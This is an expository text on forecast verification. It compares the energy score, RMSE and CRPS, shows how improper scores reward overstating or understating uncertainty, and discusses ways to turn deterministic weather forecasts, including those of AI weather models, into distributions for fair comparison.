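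Multiplying every coordinate by the same factor multiplies the energy score by that factor (or by its power $\beta$). Changing from metres per second to knots, for example, roughly doubles every forecast's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, apart from the limiting case $\beta=2$, the energy scores are the only kernel scores for vectors that scale in this way and are unaffected by shifts and rotations. A kernel such as $1-\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\lambda)$ has a fixed length scale, set by $\lambda$. Distances far above that scale all count as about 1, so a change of unit can change which forecast scores best.

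When the coordinates have different units, the energy score's ranking of forecasters can depend on the choice of units. Suppose two forecasters issue point forecasts of temperature and air pressure. One misses by 1 °C and 3 hectopascals, the other by 4 °C and 2 hectopascals. Their energy scores are √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2 and √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.5, so the first forecaster scores better. If pressure is measured in pascals, the pressure errors become 300 and 200. The energy scores are then also about 300 and 200, and the second forecaster scores better, because the temperature errors barely affect the scores.

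The usual remedy is to divide each coordinate by a typical size before computing distances, for instance by its standard deviation in past records. More generally, all the vectors can be multiplied by any fixed invertible matrix. The score remains strictly proper because the distribution of the transformed vector determines that of the original one. But the scaling must be the same for every forecaster and must not depend on the forecast. If an organiser divided the CRPS of a normal forecast by that forecast's own standard deviation, an honest forecaster would expect a score of 0.56. A forecaster who stated an extremely large standard deviation would get about 0.23, which is a better score for an uninformative forecast.

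Choosing the scale means deciding how many degrees of temperature error are as bad as one hectopascal of pressure error, which can't be derived mathematically. Variables with more coordinates also get more weight. If a forecast covers temperature at a hundred places and rainfall at one, and typical errors are about equal after scaling, rainfall contributes about a hundredth of the squared distance.

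Stevenson, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *ThousandWorlds*, faced both problems in a benchmark for machine-learning models that predict the climates of planets outside the solar system. Each prediction consists of maps on a grid of 32 latitudes by 64 longitudes. The cells of such a grid shrink towards the poles, so an unweighted distance would give the polar regions far too much influence. Stevenson and colleagues therefore use

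$$\lVert e\rVert_G=\sqrt{e^{\top}G\,e},$$

where $e$ is the vector of differences and the matrix $G$ contains a weight for each cell according to its latitude. For a point prediction the energy score is then the weighted distance to the true map, which they report as the RMSE of that map.

They report a separate energy score for each variable, in its own unit, rather than combining temperature, humidity, wind, cloud and radiation in one distance. For their best-performing method on the full dataset, the score was 0.0586 for cloud fraction and 18.7 watts per square metre for absorbed starlight. In a single unscaled distance, cloud fraction would have had almost no effect. Separate scores avoid the need to decide how much an error in one variable should count relative to an error in another, but they have a limitation that the wind farms have already illustrated. Each score still covers the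 dependence between places within one variable, but none of them would reveal a model that pairs the right temperature map with the wrong cloud map.

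## What root mean squared error measures

RMSE is closely related to the energy score. It belongs to the limiting case $\beta=2$, just outside the range in which the score is strictly proper. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the forecast $F$, and let $s^2=E\lVert X-\mu\rVert^2$ be its total variance, the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Write $X-y$ as $(X-\mu)+(\mu-y)$. The first part averages to zero, so the cross term disappears on squaring:

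$$E\lVert X-y\rVert^2=\lVert\mu-y\rVert^2+s^2.$$

Two independent draws each contribute their own variance to the squared distance between them:

$$\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert^2=\tfrac12(s^2+s^2)=s^2.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the spread altogether:

$$\mathrm{ES}_2(F,y)=\lVert\mu-y\rVert^2.$$

With $\beta=2$, the two terms for the Seattle wind forecast are 6.70 and 5.99. Their difference, 0.71, equals the squared error of the point forecast, so the full distribution and the point forecast tie. With $\beta=1$, the full distribution scored better, 0.77 against 0.84.

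If the outcome has mean $\mu_G$ and total variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is $\lVert\mu-\mu_G\rVert^2+\sigma^2$. Every forecast with the right mean attains the lowest value, $\sigma^2$, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. In the wind-farm example, forecasts A and B both have mean (0, 0), and both get a squared error of 2 whatever happens. A forecast that both farms are certain to produce exactly their usual output gets the same error, even though that outcome is impossible under A and B. RMSE is still a common way to evaluate probabilistic forecasts, according to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024).

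RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. Taking the root after averaging doesn't change how forecasts rank, but taking it before averaging can. Suppose a quantity will be 0 with probability 70% and 10 with probability 30%. The point forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 3. If we take the root on each occasion and then average, we are averaging absolute errors, and the best point forecast is 0. The difference is usually smaller for maps with many grid points, because the error of a whole map varies less from day to day than the error at a single point.

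### Three numbers called RMSE

Papers on ensembles use the name RMSE for three different quantities. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), which presents a machine-learning weather model, reports the error of the ensemble mean and acknowledges that this does not measure how well the ensemble estimates probabilities. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports both that error and the error of a single member. *Forecast verification* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2021) averages the squared errors of all members before taking the root.

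To compare the three, suppose the members are independent draws from a forecast whose mean is a distance $b$ from the true mean and whose total variance is $s^2$. Given what the forecaster knows, the outcome has total variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of the draws. The last column shows the RMSE for the Seattle forecast if it were ideal, with $\sigma^2=5.99$ and eight members.

| What is compared with the outcome | Expected squared error | For an ideal forecast | Seattle RMSE (m/s) |
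|---|---|---|---|
| Exact forecast mean | $\sigma^2+b^2$ | $\sigma^2$ | 2.45 |
| Mean of $M$ members | $\sigma^2+b^2+s^2/M$ | $\sigma^2(1+1/M)$ | 2.60 |
| One member | $\sigma^2+b^2+s^2$ | $2\sigma^2$ | 3.46 |
| Every member, then averaged | $\sigma^2+b^2+s^2$ | $2\sigma^2$ | 3.46 |

The error of the ensemble mean does not depend on spread, apart from the term $s^2/M$, which comes from having finitely many members. The other two penalise spread in full. They have the same expected value, but the average over all members is less noisy. From here on, "RMSE" alone means the error of a point forecast or of an ensemble mean.

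The term $s^2/M$ matters when ensembles differ in size. Eight draws from an ideal forecast give an RMSE about 5% higher than fifty draws from the same forecast. For a reliable ensemble, whose members are statistically interchangeable with the outcome, *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) corrects for this by multiplying the squared error of the mean by $M/(M+1)$. Subtracting $1/M$ times the members' sample variance (with divisor $M-1$) from the squared error works whether or not the ensemble is reliable.

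### Why an honest sample has √2 times the error

One member of an ideal ensemble has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, while the exact mean has $\sigma^2$, because the member and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution. A forecaster who issues one realistic member therefore has $\sqrt{2}$ times the RMSE of one who issues the smooth mean, or about 41% more, although both may have the same information.

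The meteorologist Cecil Leith derived this factor in 1974. Brenowitz and colleagues apply his result to forecasts so far ahead that the starting conditions no longer help. A single run of a perfect weather model is then equivalent to a realistic but randomly chosen day, and its error levels off at √2 times that of a perfect ensemble's mean. The best point forecast at that range is the long-term average for the season, which has no storms and resembles no actual day.

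A forecaster can also lower the RMSE by moving a forecast only partway toward the mean. Multiplying the departure of a sample from the ideal forecast's mean by a factor $a$ between 0 and 1 reduces the expected squared error from $2\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2(1+a^2)$. Halving every departure therefore lowers the RMSE by 21% without adding any information about the weather. Machine-learning models trained on squared error can smooth their forecasts in a similar way.

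Du, Mullen and Sanders (1997), in *Short-Range Ensemble Forecasting of Quantitative Precipitation*, compared Leith's formula with forecasts of a storm that crossed the eastern United States in December 1987. They ran a regional weather model 25 times from slightly different starting conditions to forecast rainfall in six-hour periods up to 36 hours ahead. Under the formula, the squared error of the mean of $M$ members is $\tfrac12(1+1/M)$ times that of a single forecast, so with 25 members the RMSE should fall to 72% of a single forecast's. The RMSE came close to that at 12 and 18 hours, when the model's average rainfall was about right, but was typically 85% or higher.

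The formula assumes an ideal ensemble, and the table above suggests two departures from this ideal that could give 85%. The members could share an error $b$ of about 1.2 times $\sigma$, which averaging cannot remove, or they could have only about 40% of the variance they should, which leaves less scatter to average away. The ratio alone can't distinguish these explanations. Du and colleagues mention model error, and their model did produce far too much rain later in the forecast. The formula was more accurate about the number of members needed. It implies that eight to ten members achieve about 90% of the reduction available from 25, as Du and colleagues found.

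### Averaging helps bad ensembles too

The advantage of the ensemble mean does not depend on the ensemble being ideal, or even good. For any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_M$ with average $\bar x$,

$$\frac1M\sum_{i}\lVert x_i-y\rVert^2=\lVert\bar x-y\rVert^2+\frac1M\sum_{i}\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2,$$

so the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. Rougier, in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error*, proves the inequality from the convexity of the square, an argument that also covers absolute errors. Rougier adds that the corresponding statement for RMSE, that the mean's RMSE can't exceed the average of the members' RMSEs, is likely but not certain. In fact it is certain. Up to a constant, RMSE is the length of the vector of all errors, and by the triangle inequality the length of an average is at most the average of the lengths.

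Rougier wanted to explain a pattern in the fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The average of the climate simulators had a lower RMSE than more than half of the individual simulators on every variable, and often lower than all of them. Suppose that simulator $i$ has a constant bias $\mu_i$ plus independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$ at each place. Its mean squared error is then about $\mu_i^2+\sigma^2$. For the average of $k$ simulators, it is about $\bar\mu^2+\sigma^2/k$, where $\bar\mu$ is the average bias. The average can have the lowest error even if the biases don't cancel. Rougier ran a simulation with 42 simulators and only 22 places, with biases between $-\sigma/2$ and $\sigma$. For each of 30 sets of biases, the average had a lower RMSE than every simulator with a probability of at least 0.94.

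A low RMSE for an ensemble mean is therefore weak evidence that the ensemble describes uncertainty well. Rougier also warns that if funding and prestige depend on squared error, research groups will be tempted to publish averages instead of their best simulator's output. An average of possible climates may not itself be possible. If one map has a storm in the north and another has it in the south, their average has two weak storms, which makes it a poor input for a regional model or flood-risk study.

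### Adding the variance rewards hiding it

Since the squared error of the mean ignores spread, one might add a term for spread. Consider the general form

$$E\lVert X-y\rVert^2-c\,E\lVert X-X'\rVert^2=\lVert\mu-y\rVert^2+(1-2c)\,s^2.$$

With $c=\tfrac12$, this score is the squared error of the mean. For smaller $c$, the best variance to state is zero, and for larger $c$, a forecaster can lower the score without limit by stating ever larger variances. No value of $c$ makes the true variance the best report, because the score is linear in $s^2$. When the distances are not squared, $c=\tfrac12$ does make the true distribution the best report.

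The case $c=0$, for a single quantity, is the predictive model choice criterion, where lower scores are better. A forecaster with the right mean can halve the expected score by claiming certainty instead of reporting the true uncertainty. Suppose the true standard deviation is 3. An honest forecaster with the right mean has an expected score of 9 + 9 = 18. A forecaster whose mean is off by 2 and who claims to be certain has an expected score of 9 + 4 + 0 = 13. The overconfident forecaster has the lower expected score whenever the error in the mean is smaller than the true standard deviation.

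The criterion ranks forecasts sensibly if they are known to be reliable. Their variance equals their squared error on average, so the criterion is twice the mean squared error and the sharper forecast scores better. But the criterion gives forecasters no incentive to be reliable.

Gneiting and Raftery show that the same problem affects a score that resembles the CRPS. The CRPS compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with a step at the outcome. The other score compares the forecast's quantiles with the outcome and averages the squared differences. The quantiles of a distribution, taken at evenly spread probabilities, are just its values in order, so this average is $E(X-y)^2$, the squared error averaged over draws from the forecast. The best report again puts all probability on the mean.

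This happens with any measure of error, not only squared error. Let $g(x)$ be the expected error of the point forecast $x$. The error averaged over members has the expected value $E\,g(X)$, which can't be lower than the smallest value of $g$. A forecaster achieves that value by putting all the probability on the point where $g$ is smallest. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) accordingly notes that a collapsed point forecast would minimise the first term of the energy score if that term stood alone.

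The same thing can happen when researchers fit a model rather than compare finished forecasts. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) studies models that include random variation in how drivers follow the car in front. It shows that when a score penalizes variance and has no term to offset the penalty, fitting pushes the variance to the edge of its allowed range. The energy score's spread term fixes this, but changing the exponent or the measured quantity does not.

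### When the mean is enough

RMSE is the right measure for users who need only the mean. If a grid operator pays a fixed price per unit of energy, the expected bill depends only on expected production. For several wind farms, expected total production is the sum of their expected outputs, even if those outputs are correlated. Using a score that also depends on the forecast's spread could lead this operator to choose a forecaster who predicts the mean less accurately.

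However, the mean must be of the quantity the operator needs to know, which here is power. The power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed. If the speed is equally likely to be 8 or 12 metres per second, the mean speed is 10 and its cube is 1,000, but the mean of the cubes is 1,120. The operator should therefore ask for a forecast of power and compute the RMSE of that forecast.

Brenowitz and colleagues defend RMSE even for users who care about uncertainty. In a calibrated ensemble with many members, the average variance equals the mean squared error of the ensemble mean, so a lower RMSE implies a sharper ensemble. If an ensemble's spread is wrong, stretching or shrinking the members around their mean can correct it without changing the RMSE. On this view, the ensemble with the lowest RMSE is the best one, even if its spread needs correcting.

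This is a good argument for ensembles that need only a single correction factor. It fails if the uncertainty varies from day to day and one forecaster knows which days are more uncertain. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 on half of the days and 3 on the others. One forecaster states 1 and 3 on the right days, while another states √5, about 2.24, every day. Both have the right mean and an RMSE of 2.24, and each one's average stated variance is 5, equal to the mean squared error. Multiplying the second forecaster's standard deviation by a single factor would not produce the first forecaster's values. Brenowitz and colleagues use the CRPS for ensembles that are not calibrated.

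### When the CRPS follows from RMSE

Leung and colleagues worked out when the CRPS is a fixed multiple of RMSE, so that one could be calculated from the other. They assume that forecasts and outcomes are normal, and that every forecast has the same relative bias and the same spread ratio. The relative bias $b$ is now the error of the forecast mean divided by the true standard deviation $\sigma$, and the spread ratio $r$ is the stated standard deviation divided by the true one. The forecasts may be wrong, but they must all be wrong in the same proportion. The expected CRPS of a forecast is then $\sigma f(b,r)$, where

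$$f(b,r)=-\frac r{\sqrt\pi}+\sqrt{\frac{2(1+r^2)}\pi}\;e^{-b^2/(2(1+r^2))}+b\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac b{\sqrt{2(1+r^2)}}\right)$$

and erf is the error function, a rescaled version of the normal cumulative distribution. Over many forecasts,

$$\frac{\mathrm{CRPS}}{\mathrm{RMSE}}=\frac{f(b,r)}{\sqrt{1+b^2+r^2}}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt{1+h}}.$$

$h$ is the variance of the stated standard deviations divided by the square of their average, so it is zero when the uncertainty is constant. The RMSE in this formula is the one averaged over members. For reliable forecasts with constant uncertainty, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40. If the RMSE uses the exact forecast mean instead, the $r^2$ under the first root disappears and the ratio is $1/\sqrt\pi$, about 0.56. Confusing the two kinds of RMSE therefore causes an error of a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

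For the forecaster who states 1 and 3 on the right days, $h$ is 0.25, and the formula gives an expected CRPS of 2.24 × 0.56 / √1.25 = 1.13. The forecaster who always states 2.24 has a spread ratio that changes from day to day, so the formula doesn't apply. A direct calculation gives 1.21.

Leung and colleagues report that the ratio of CRPS to RMSE barely changes with a small bias but rises by 2.6% if the stated standard deviation is 5% too small. Almost all of that rise comes from the RMSE averaged over members, which improves as the stated spread shrinks. Understating the spread by 5% lowers this RMSE by about 2.5% and worsens the expected CRPS by only about 0.06%.

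They tested the formula on simulated two-dimensional turbulence, with four-member ensembles from 30 starting dates. They created the true flow and the members in the same way, so the ensembles were reliable by design. The CRPS of the velocities and the RMSE divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$ stayed within a factor of two of each other while both grew by several orders of magnitude. In a 48-member ensemble from one starting date, varying uncertainty explained most of the gap, with $h$ reaching about 1. The distributions also became visibly non-normal, but this had little effect on the ratio.

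The test supports the formula for reliable forecasts of a single quantity. It could not cover biased or overconfident ensembles, for which a user would need to know $b$ and $r$ before calculating the CRPS from RMSE. The two measures will rank two reliable forecasters with the same $h$ in the same order. If their reliability is in doubt, RMSE can't replace the CRPS, because the conversion depends on the calibration errors that the CRPS is supposed to penalise.

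## Two forecasters with the same error: how far apart they score

Suppose that two forecasters have the same information, and that given this information the outcome $Y$ has distribution $G$ with mean $\mu$. One of them issues only the point forecast $\mu$. The other issues $G$ itself, the ideal forecast. Since both forecasts have the same mean, the two forecasters have the same error on every occasion and the same RMSE. Their expected energy scores are

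$$\text{point forecast: }E\lVert Y-\mu\rVert,\qquad\text{ideal forecast: }\tfrac12E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

where $Y'$ is a second independent draw from $G$. The ideal forecaster's score has this form because a draw from the forecast is distributed just like the outcome. The mean distance from the draws to the outcome is therefore $E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$, and the spread term takes away half of it.

### A ratio of √2 for normal distributions

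If $G$ is normal, $Y-Y'$ is normal with mean zero and twice the covariance of $Y$. It has the same distribution as $\sqrt2\,(Y-\mu)$, so

$$\tfrac12E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert=\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}\,E\lVert Y-\mu\rVert=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,E\lVert Y-\mu\rVert.$$

The point forecaster's expected score is √2 times the ideal forecaster's, or 41% higher. This ratio does not depend on the number of coordinates, their variances or their correlations.

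For a single quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected score is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.798\sigma$ for the mean alone and $\sigma/\sqrt\pi\approx0.564\sigma$ for the full distribution. The formula of Leung and colleagues gives the same values when the bias is zero and the spread ratio is 0 or 1, respectively. If the Seattle wind forecast was ideal, its expected energy score was 1.51 metres per second, against 2.14 for its mean alone, and both had an expected RMSE of 2.45. The ratio of the two scores is about 1.41 in both examples. Real forecasts can come close to this, as the time-series model did in the wind-farm case study from Gneiting's talk, with a ratio of 1.39.

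Issuing one realistic sample instead of the mean raises a forecaster's RMSE by a factor of √2. Under the energy score, such a sample has an expected score of $E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$, which is twice the expected score of the ideal forecast for any distribution. For normal outcomes, the mean scores better than a single sample by a factor of √2 under both measures, but only the energy score ranks the full distribution ahead of the mean.

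The 41% is an average, and on some days the point forecast scores better. For a single normally distributed quantity, this happens whenever the outcome falls within about 0.26 standard deviations of the mean, or roughly one day in five.

### Other distributions: between 1 and 2

Outside the normal case the ratio can be larger or smaller than √2, but it always lies between 1 and 2. For the lower bound, go from $Y$ to $Y'$ by way of $\mu$. The detour can't be shorter than the direct route, so

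$$\lVert Y-Y'\rVert\le\lVert Y-\mu\rVert+\lVert\mu-Y'\rVert.$$

Taking expectations gives $E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert\le2E\lVert Y-\mu\rVert$. Half of the left side is the ideal forecaster's score, so the point forecaster can't do better. For the upper bound, hold $Y$ fixed and average $Y-Y'$ over $Y'$, which gives $Y-\mu$. By Jensen's inequality, the length of an average is at most the average of the lengths:

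$$\lVert Y-\mu\rVert\le E\bigl[\lVert Y-Y'\rVert\,\big|\,Y\bigr].$$

Averaging over $Y$ as well gives $E\lVert Y-\mu\rVert\le E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$, and the right side is twice the ideal score.

A variable with two equally likely values reaches the upper bound. If $Y$ is +1 or −1, the mean is 0, where no outcome ever falls, so a forecast of 0 always misses by 1. Two independent outcomes differ by 2 half of the time and are equal otherwise, so their average difference is 1 and the ideal score is ½ × 1 = 0.5. The pair of wind farms that always move together is the same case in two dimensions. The point forecast (0, 0) scores 1.41 and the true distribution scores 0.71.

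The ratio approaches 1 when the outcome nearly always equals its mean. Let $Y$ be 0 with probability 99%, and +1 or −1 with probability 0.5% each. The point forecast 0 has an expected score of 0.01 and the ideal forecast has 0.00995, so leaving out the possibility of ±1 worsens the expected score by only half a percent.

With many independent coordinates of similar size, the ratio returns to about √2 even if no coordinate is normal. The squared lengths of $Y-\mu$ and $Y-Y'$ are then sums of many independent terms, so they vary little relative to their size. The first is close to the total variance and the second to twice the total variance. For independent coordinates that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the ratio is 2 with one coordinate, 1.66 with two and 1.43 with ten. Neighbouring points on weather maps are strongly correlated, so a map behaves as if it had far fewer coordinates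 than grid points.

### What a wrong spread costs

Between the point forecast and the ideal forecast lie the forecasters who state some uncertainty but not the right amount. Suppose the truth is normal, the forecast is normal with the right mean, and every standard deviation in the forecast is $s$ times the true one, with the correlations unchanged. The difference between a forecast draw and the outcome is then $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ times as large as $Y-\mu$, in distribution, and the difference between two forecast draws is $\sqrt2\,s$ times as large. The expected energy score is therefore

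$$\Bigl(\sqrt{1+s^2}-\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\Bigr)E\lVert Y-\mu\rVert.$$

Dividing by the ideal score gives

$$\frac{\text{expected score}}{\text{ideal score}}=\sqrt{2(1+s^2)}-s,$$

again for any number of coordinates and any covariance.

| Stated spread relative to the true spread, $s$ | Score relative to ideal |
|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast) | 1.414 |
| 0.25 | 1.208 |
| 0.5 | 1.081 |
| 0.9 | 1.003 |
| 1 (ideal) | 1.000 |
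| 1.5 | 1.050 |
| 2 | 1.162 |
| 2√2 ≈ 2.83 | 1.414 |
| 4 | 1.831 |

The RMSE is the same in every row. Halving the spread worsens the energy score by 8%, while removing it altogether, which leaves a point forecast, worsens it by 41%, so a forecaster with a very rough idea of the uncertainty gets most of the benefit. A forecast that is too wide scores better than the point forecast until it overstates the spread by a factor of 2√2, and worse beyond that.

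The penalty for overstating the spread by a factor $k$ is $k$ times the penalty for understating it by the same factor, so doubling the spread is penalized twice as much as halving it. This follows from the symmetry of the energy distance. Stating a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 incurs the same penalty as stating 1 when the truth is 2. But in the second case the ideal score is twice as large, so the penalty is half as large relative to that score.

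Near $s=1$ the curve is very flat. The relative loss is about $(s-1)^2/4$, so a 10% error in the spread worsens the score by only about 0.25%. *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* provides a check using past forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It used the tenth member of each ensemble as the outcome for the other nine, which made the ensembles reliable by design. With only five years of forecasts, different ways of subtracting the long-term average changed the ratio of spread to error by about 12%. The CRPS changed by less than 0.5%, in line with the 0.3–0.4% that the formula gives.

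That work also applies the curve to forecasters who don't know the true mean. If the errors of the forecast mean are normal and average to zero, the RMSE of that mean replaces the true standard deviation, and $s$ becomes the ratio of spread to RMSE. For the sea-level pressure ensemble that Gneiting and Raftery examined, $s$ was about 0.65. On this approximation, the ensemble's overconfidence made its CRPS only about 4% worse than the best attainable with the same mean. A spread about a third too small is a serious fault, but readers could easily miss it in a table of average scores.

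Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, use the same kind of normal approximation at ECMWF to explain why the CRPS differs between two sets of forecasts. In their 2020 slides on this work, they warn that choosing an ensemble's settings by the CRPS of its raw output leads to too much spread if the ensemble is biased. Under Leung and colleagues' formula, a forecast whose mean is off by one true standard deviation gets its best CRPS when its stated spread is about 1.47 times the true one. The extra spread is sensible for a forecaster who can't remove the bias, because the bias makes the errors larger. A developer who can remove it would do better to correct the bias first and then adjust the spread.

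### A rare event

Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing, and the outcome is recorded as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal forecast assigns probability 1% to 1 and 99% to 0. Two deterministic forecasters each issue a single number instead. One issues the mean, 0.01, and the other issues 0, which means "no failure".

| Forecast | RMSE | Expected energy score | Relative to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
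| 1% chance of the event (ideal) | 0.0995 | 0.0099 | 1.00 |
| The value 0.01, for certain | 0.0995 | 0.0198 | 2.00 |
| The value 0, for certain | 0.1000 | 0.0100 | 1.01 |

The mean has the best RMSE of any point forecast, but its energy score is exactly twice the ideal score for any probability $p$ of the event, since its expected score is $2p(1-p)$ and the ideal score is $p(1-p)$. The forecast "no event" has a slightly worse RMSE, but its energy score is only 1% above the ideal.

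Over a hundred days with one event, the forecast 0.01 is off by 0.01 on 99 days and by 0.99 on the other, a total of 1.98. The forecast 0 is right on 99 days and off by 1 on the other, a total of 1. It does better because the median, here 0, has the smallest expected distance to the outcome. Of the 0.0099 that the mean forecaster loses relative to the ideal, 0.0098 comes from choosing the mean instead of the median and only 0.0001 from omitting the uncertainty. For symmetric distributions such as the normal, the median equals the mean, so the whole loss comes from omitting the uncertainty. A large gap in energy scores between a deterministic and a probabilistic forecaster therefore doesn't always reflect how well they describe uncertainty. If the outcomes are skewed, also scoring the median of the probabilistic forecast as a point forecast helps separate the two sources of loss.

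The energy score can give only a small penalty for missing uncertainty, as the score of "no event" shows. With outcomes 0 and 1, the energy score equals the Brier score, and stating 0% when the true probability is 1% worsens the expected score by 0.01², the same as stating 2%. The logarithmic score would give "no event" an infinite expected penalty. A difference of 0.01² is also hard to detect. If days are independent, the expected difference between the ideal forecast and "no event" reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,600 days, with around 16 events.

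The difference can still matter a great deal to someone who has to act. Suppose protection costs 1 unit a day and prevents damage of 1,000 units. A user who believes the 1% forecast buys protection for 1 unit a day, while one who believes "no event" goes without it and loses 10 units a day on average. The energy score doesn't include these costs, and rescaling the data can't add them.

### Is it fair to treat a point forecast as certain?

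One objection to these comparisons is that they treat a single-number forecast as a claim of certainty, which the forecaster never made. A forecaster who says "12 degrees" doesn't usually mean that 12.1 degrees is impossible. Perhaps someone asked for one number, and everyone involved knows that such numbers have errors. The comparisons nevertheless score the forecast as a distribution with all its probability on 12 degrees.

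Whether the objection holds depends on the purpose of the comparison. A user who will receive only a number or only a distribution should compare the two as they stand, because the number alone gives no information about the likely error. But a researcher who wants to know which of two models contains more information about the weather has good reason to object, since anyone with a record of past errors could add some uncertainty to the point forecast. Researchers have therefore developed ways to turn point forecasts into distributions before scoring them.

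### Adding past errors

The simplest way is to put a distribution around each new forecast, with its width set by the forecaster's past errors. *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models* (2018) uses normal distributions and looks for the standard deviation that gives the best CRPS. This standard deviation has to be estimated from many cases, because one case is weak evidence of the right value. If the forecast misses by $\varepsilon$, the best standard deviation for that case is $|\varepsilon|/\sqrt{\ln2}$, about 1.2 times the miss. The paper notes that an overconfident standard deviation below this value can score the same as an underconfident one above it.

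In the earlier example, the true standard deviation is 1 on half of the days and 3 on the others. The forecaster who issues only the mean has an expected CRPS of 1.60, and the ideal forecaster has 1.13. The point forecaster's past errors have a standard deviation of √5, and issuing a normal distribution of that width every day lowers the score to 1.21. A constant spread thus recovers about five sixths of the ideal forecaster's advantage. The remaining sixth comes from knowing which days are more uncertain, which cannot be learned from the point forecaster's past errors. For many practical comparisons this remainder is the interesting part, because achieving it takes an ensemble or some other model of uncertainty. Leutbecher and Haiden's slides likewise describe the CRPS as rather insensitive to day-to-day variations in spread.

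*Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a study of AI models for long-range weather forecasts, used a linear statistical model as a simple baseline. The model is deterministic, so the study gave it a spread by adding historical departures from the average climate to its forecast. A second version used a normal distribution based on the model's own estimated errors. The two versions had very similar CRPS values globally, but the normal distribution was somewhat better over the tropical oceans, where the linear model is most skilful and the historical departures are too wide. In both versions, the spread doesn't depend on the initial state of the atmosphere. The study kept the historical departures partly because its climatological baseline used them too, so any difference in CRPS between the two baselines came from their means.

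For several quantities at once, the added errors need the right dependence structure as well as the right size. Independent errors would make a regional average look too certain, just as they would the total output of several wind farms. Berrocal, Raftery and Gneiting (2007), in *Combining Spatial Statistical and Ensemble Information in Probabilistic Weather Forecasts*, describe a method that takes a single temperature map and adds simulated maps of errors:

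1. Correct the forecast for systematic errors by linear regression on the last 25 days.
2. For each pair of weather stations, take half the squared difference between their remaining errors, and average these values over pairs that are about equally far apart.
3. Fit a curve to the averages. It gives the variance of a smooth error component, the rate at which its correlation decays with distance, and the variance of a separate noise at each station.
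4. Draw random error maps with these properties and add each one to the corrected forecast.

The result is an ensemble of any size, built from one deterministic forecast, that can be evaluated with the energy score. Berrocal and colleagues then extended the method to all eight members of the University of Washington ensemble, so that the uncertainty could also reflect how much the members disagreed. In 48-hour temperature forecasts for 2004, the extended method generally did better than adding errors to a single forecast, both at individual stations and for regional averages. The ensemble added information that past errors did not provide, even when they were given a realistic spatial pattern.

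### Lagged ensembles

An evaluator who adds past errors must still choose such things as the length of the record and the shape of the distribution. In January 2024, when the leading AI weather models were mostly deterministic, Brenowitz and colleagues proposed avoiding some of these choices by using the lagged ensemble, an idea from the 1980s. Its members are forecasts from forecasting centres' archives that started at different times but are valid for the same moment. They can serve as an ensemble because small differences between their starting states grow as the forecasts run.

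Brenowitz and colleagues used nine members, started 12 hours apart, from two days before the nominal starting time to two days after it. Members started after that time would not yet exist when a real forecast is due, so the method only works for evaluating past forecasts. The researchers scored forecasts from January to October 2018 against a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model.

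They first tested whether a lagged ensemble can stand in for a real one. They compared the lagged ensemble of ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast with the centre's operational ensemble at five days ahead, using the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather. The two ensembles' CRPS values had a correlation of 0.82 across starting dates. The lagged ensemble scored better on average, but this is an artefact of some of its members having started up to two days later.

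Brenowitz and colleagues then compared two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, with the ECMWF model. GraphCast's single forecasts had the lowest RMSE, and its advantage grew with forecast length. But the lagged ensembles of all three models were nearly tied in CRPS and in the RMSE of the ensemble mean, and Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for the 500-hectopascal height at many lead times. Brenowitz and colleagues attribute this to GraphCast's training on errors up to three days ahead, which smooths its forecasts. Smoothing lowers the RMSE of a single forecast much as averaging an ensemble does, so GraphCast's advantage largely disappears once every model's forecasts are averaged.

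A lagged ensemble is thus a harder test of a model than adding past errors, because the model has to produce the spread itself through forecasts that drift apart at a realistic rate. The test is relevant for a model meant to become the core of an ensemble, but strict for one meant to deliver a single good number. Brenowitz and colleagues call their choice of window somewhat arbitrary, and they weight all members equally although the more recent ones are more accurate. They add that the method may favour deterministic models over models built to produce random samples.

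### The potential CRPS

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, derive the uncertainty from the data. (AIWP and NWP stand for weather prediction by AI and by physics-based numerical models.) They were concerned that RMSE favours AI models, because developers can train them on squared error, while physics-based models have no such target. Their measure, the potential CRPS, is the best mean CRPS that anyone could have achieved by attaching distributions to a model's forecasts afterwards, provided that a higher forecast never gets a lower distribution. That is, if $x_i\le x_j$, every quantile of the distribution for $x_i$ must be at most the same quantile for $x_j$.

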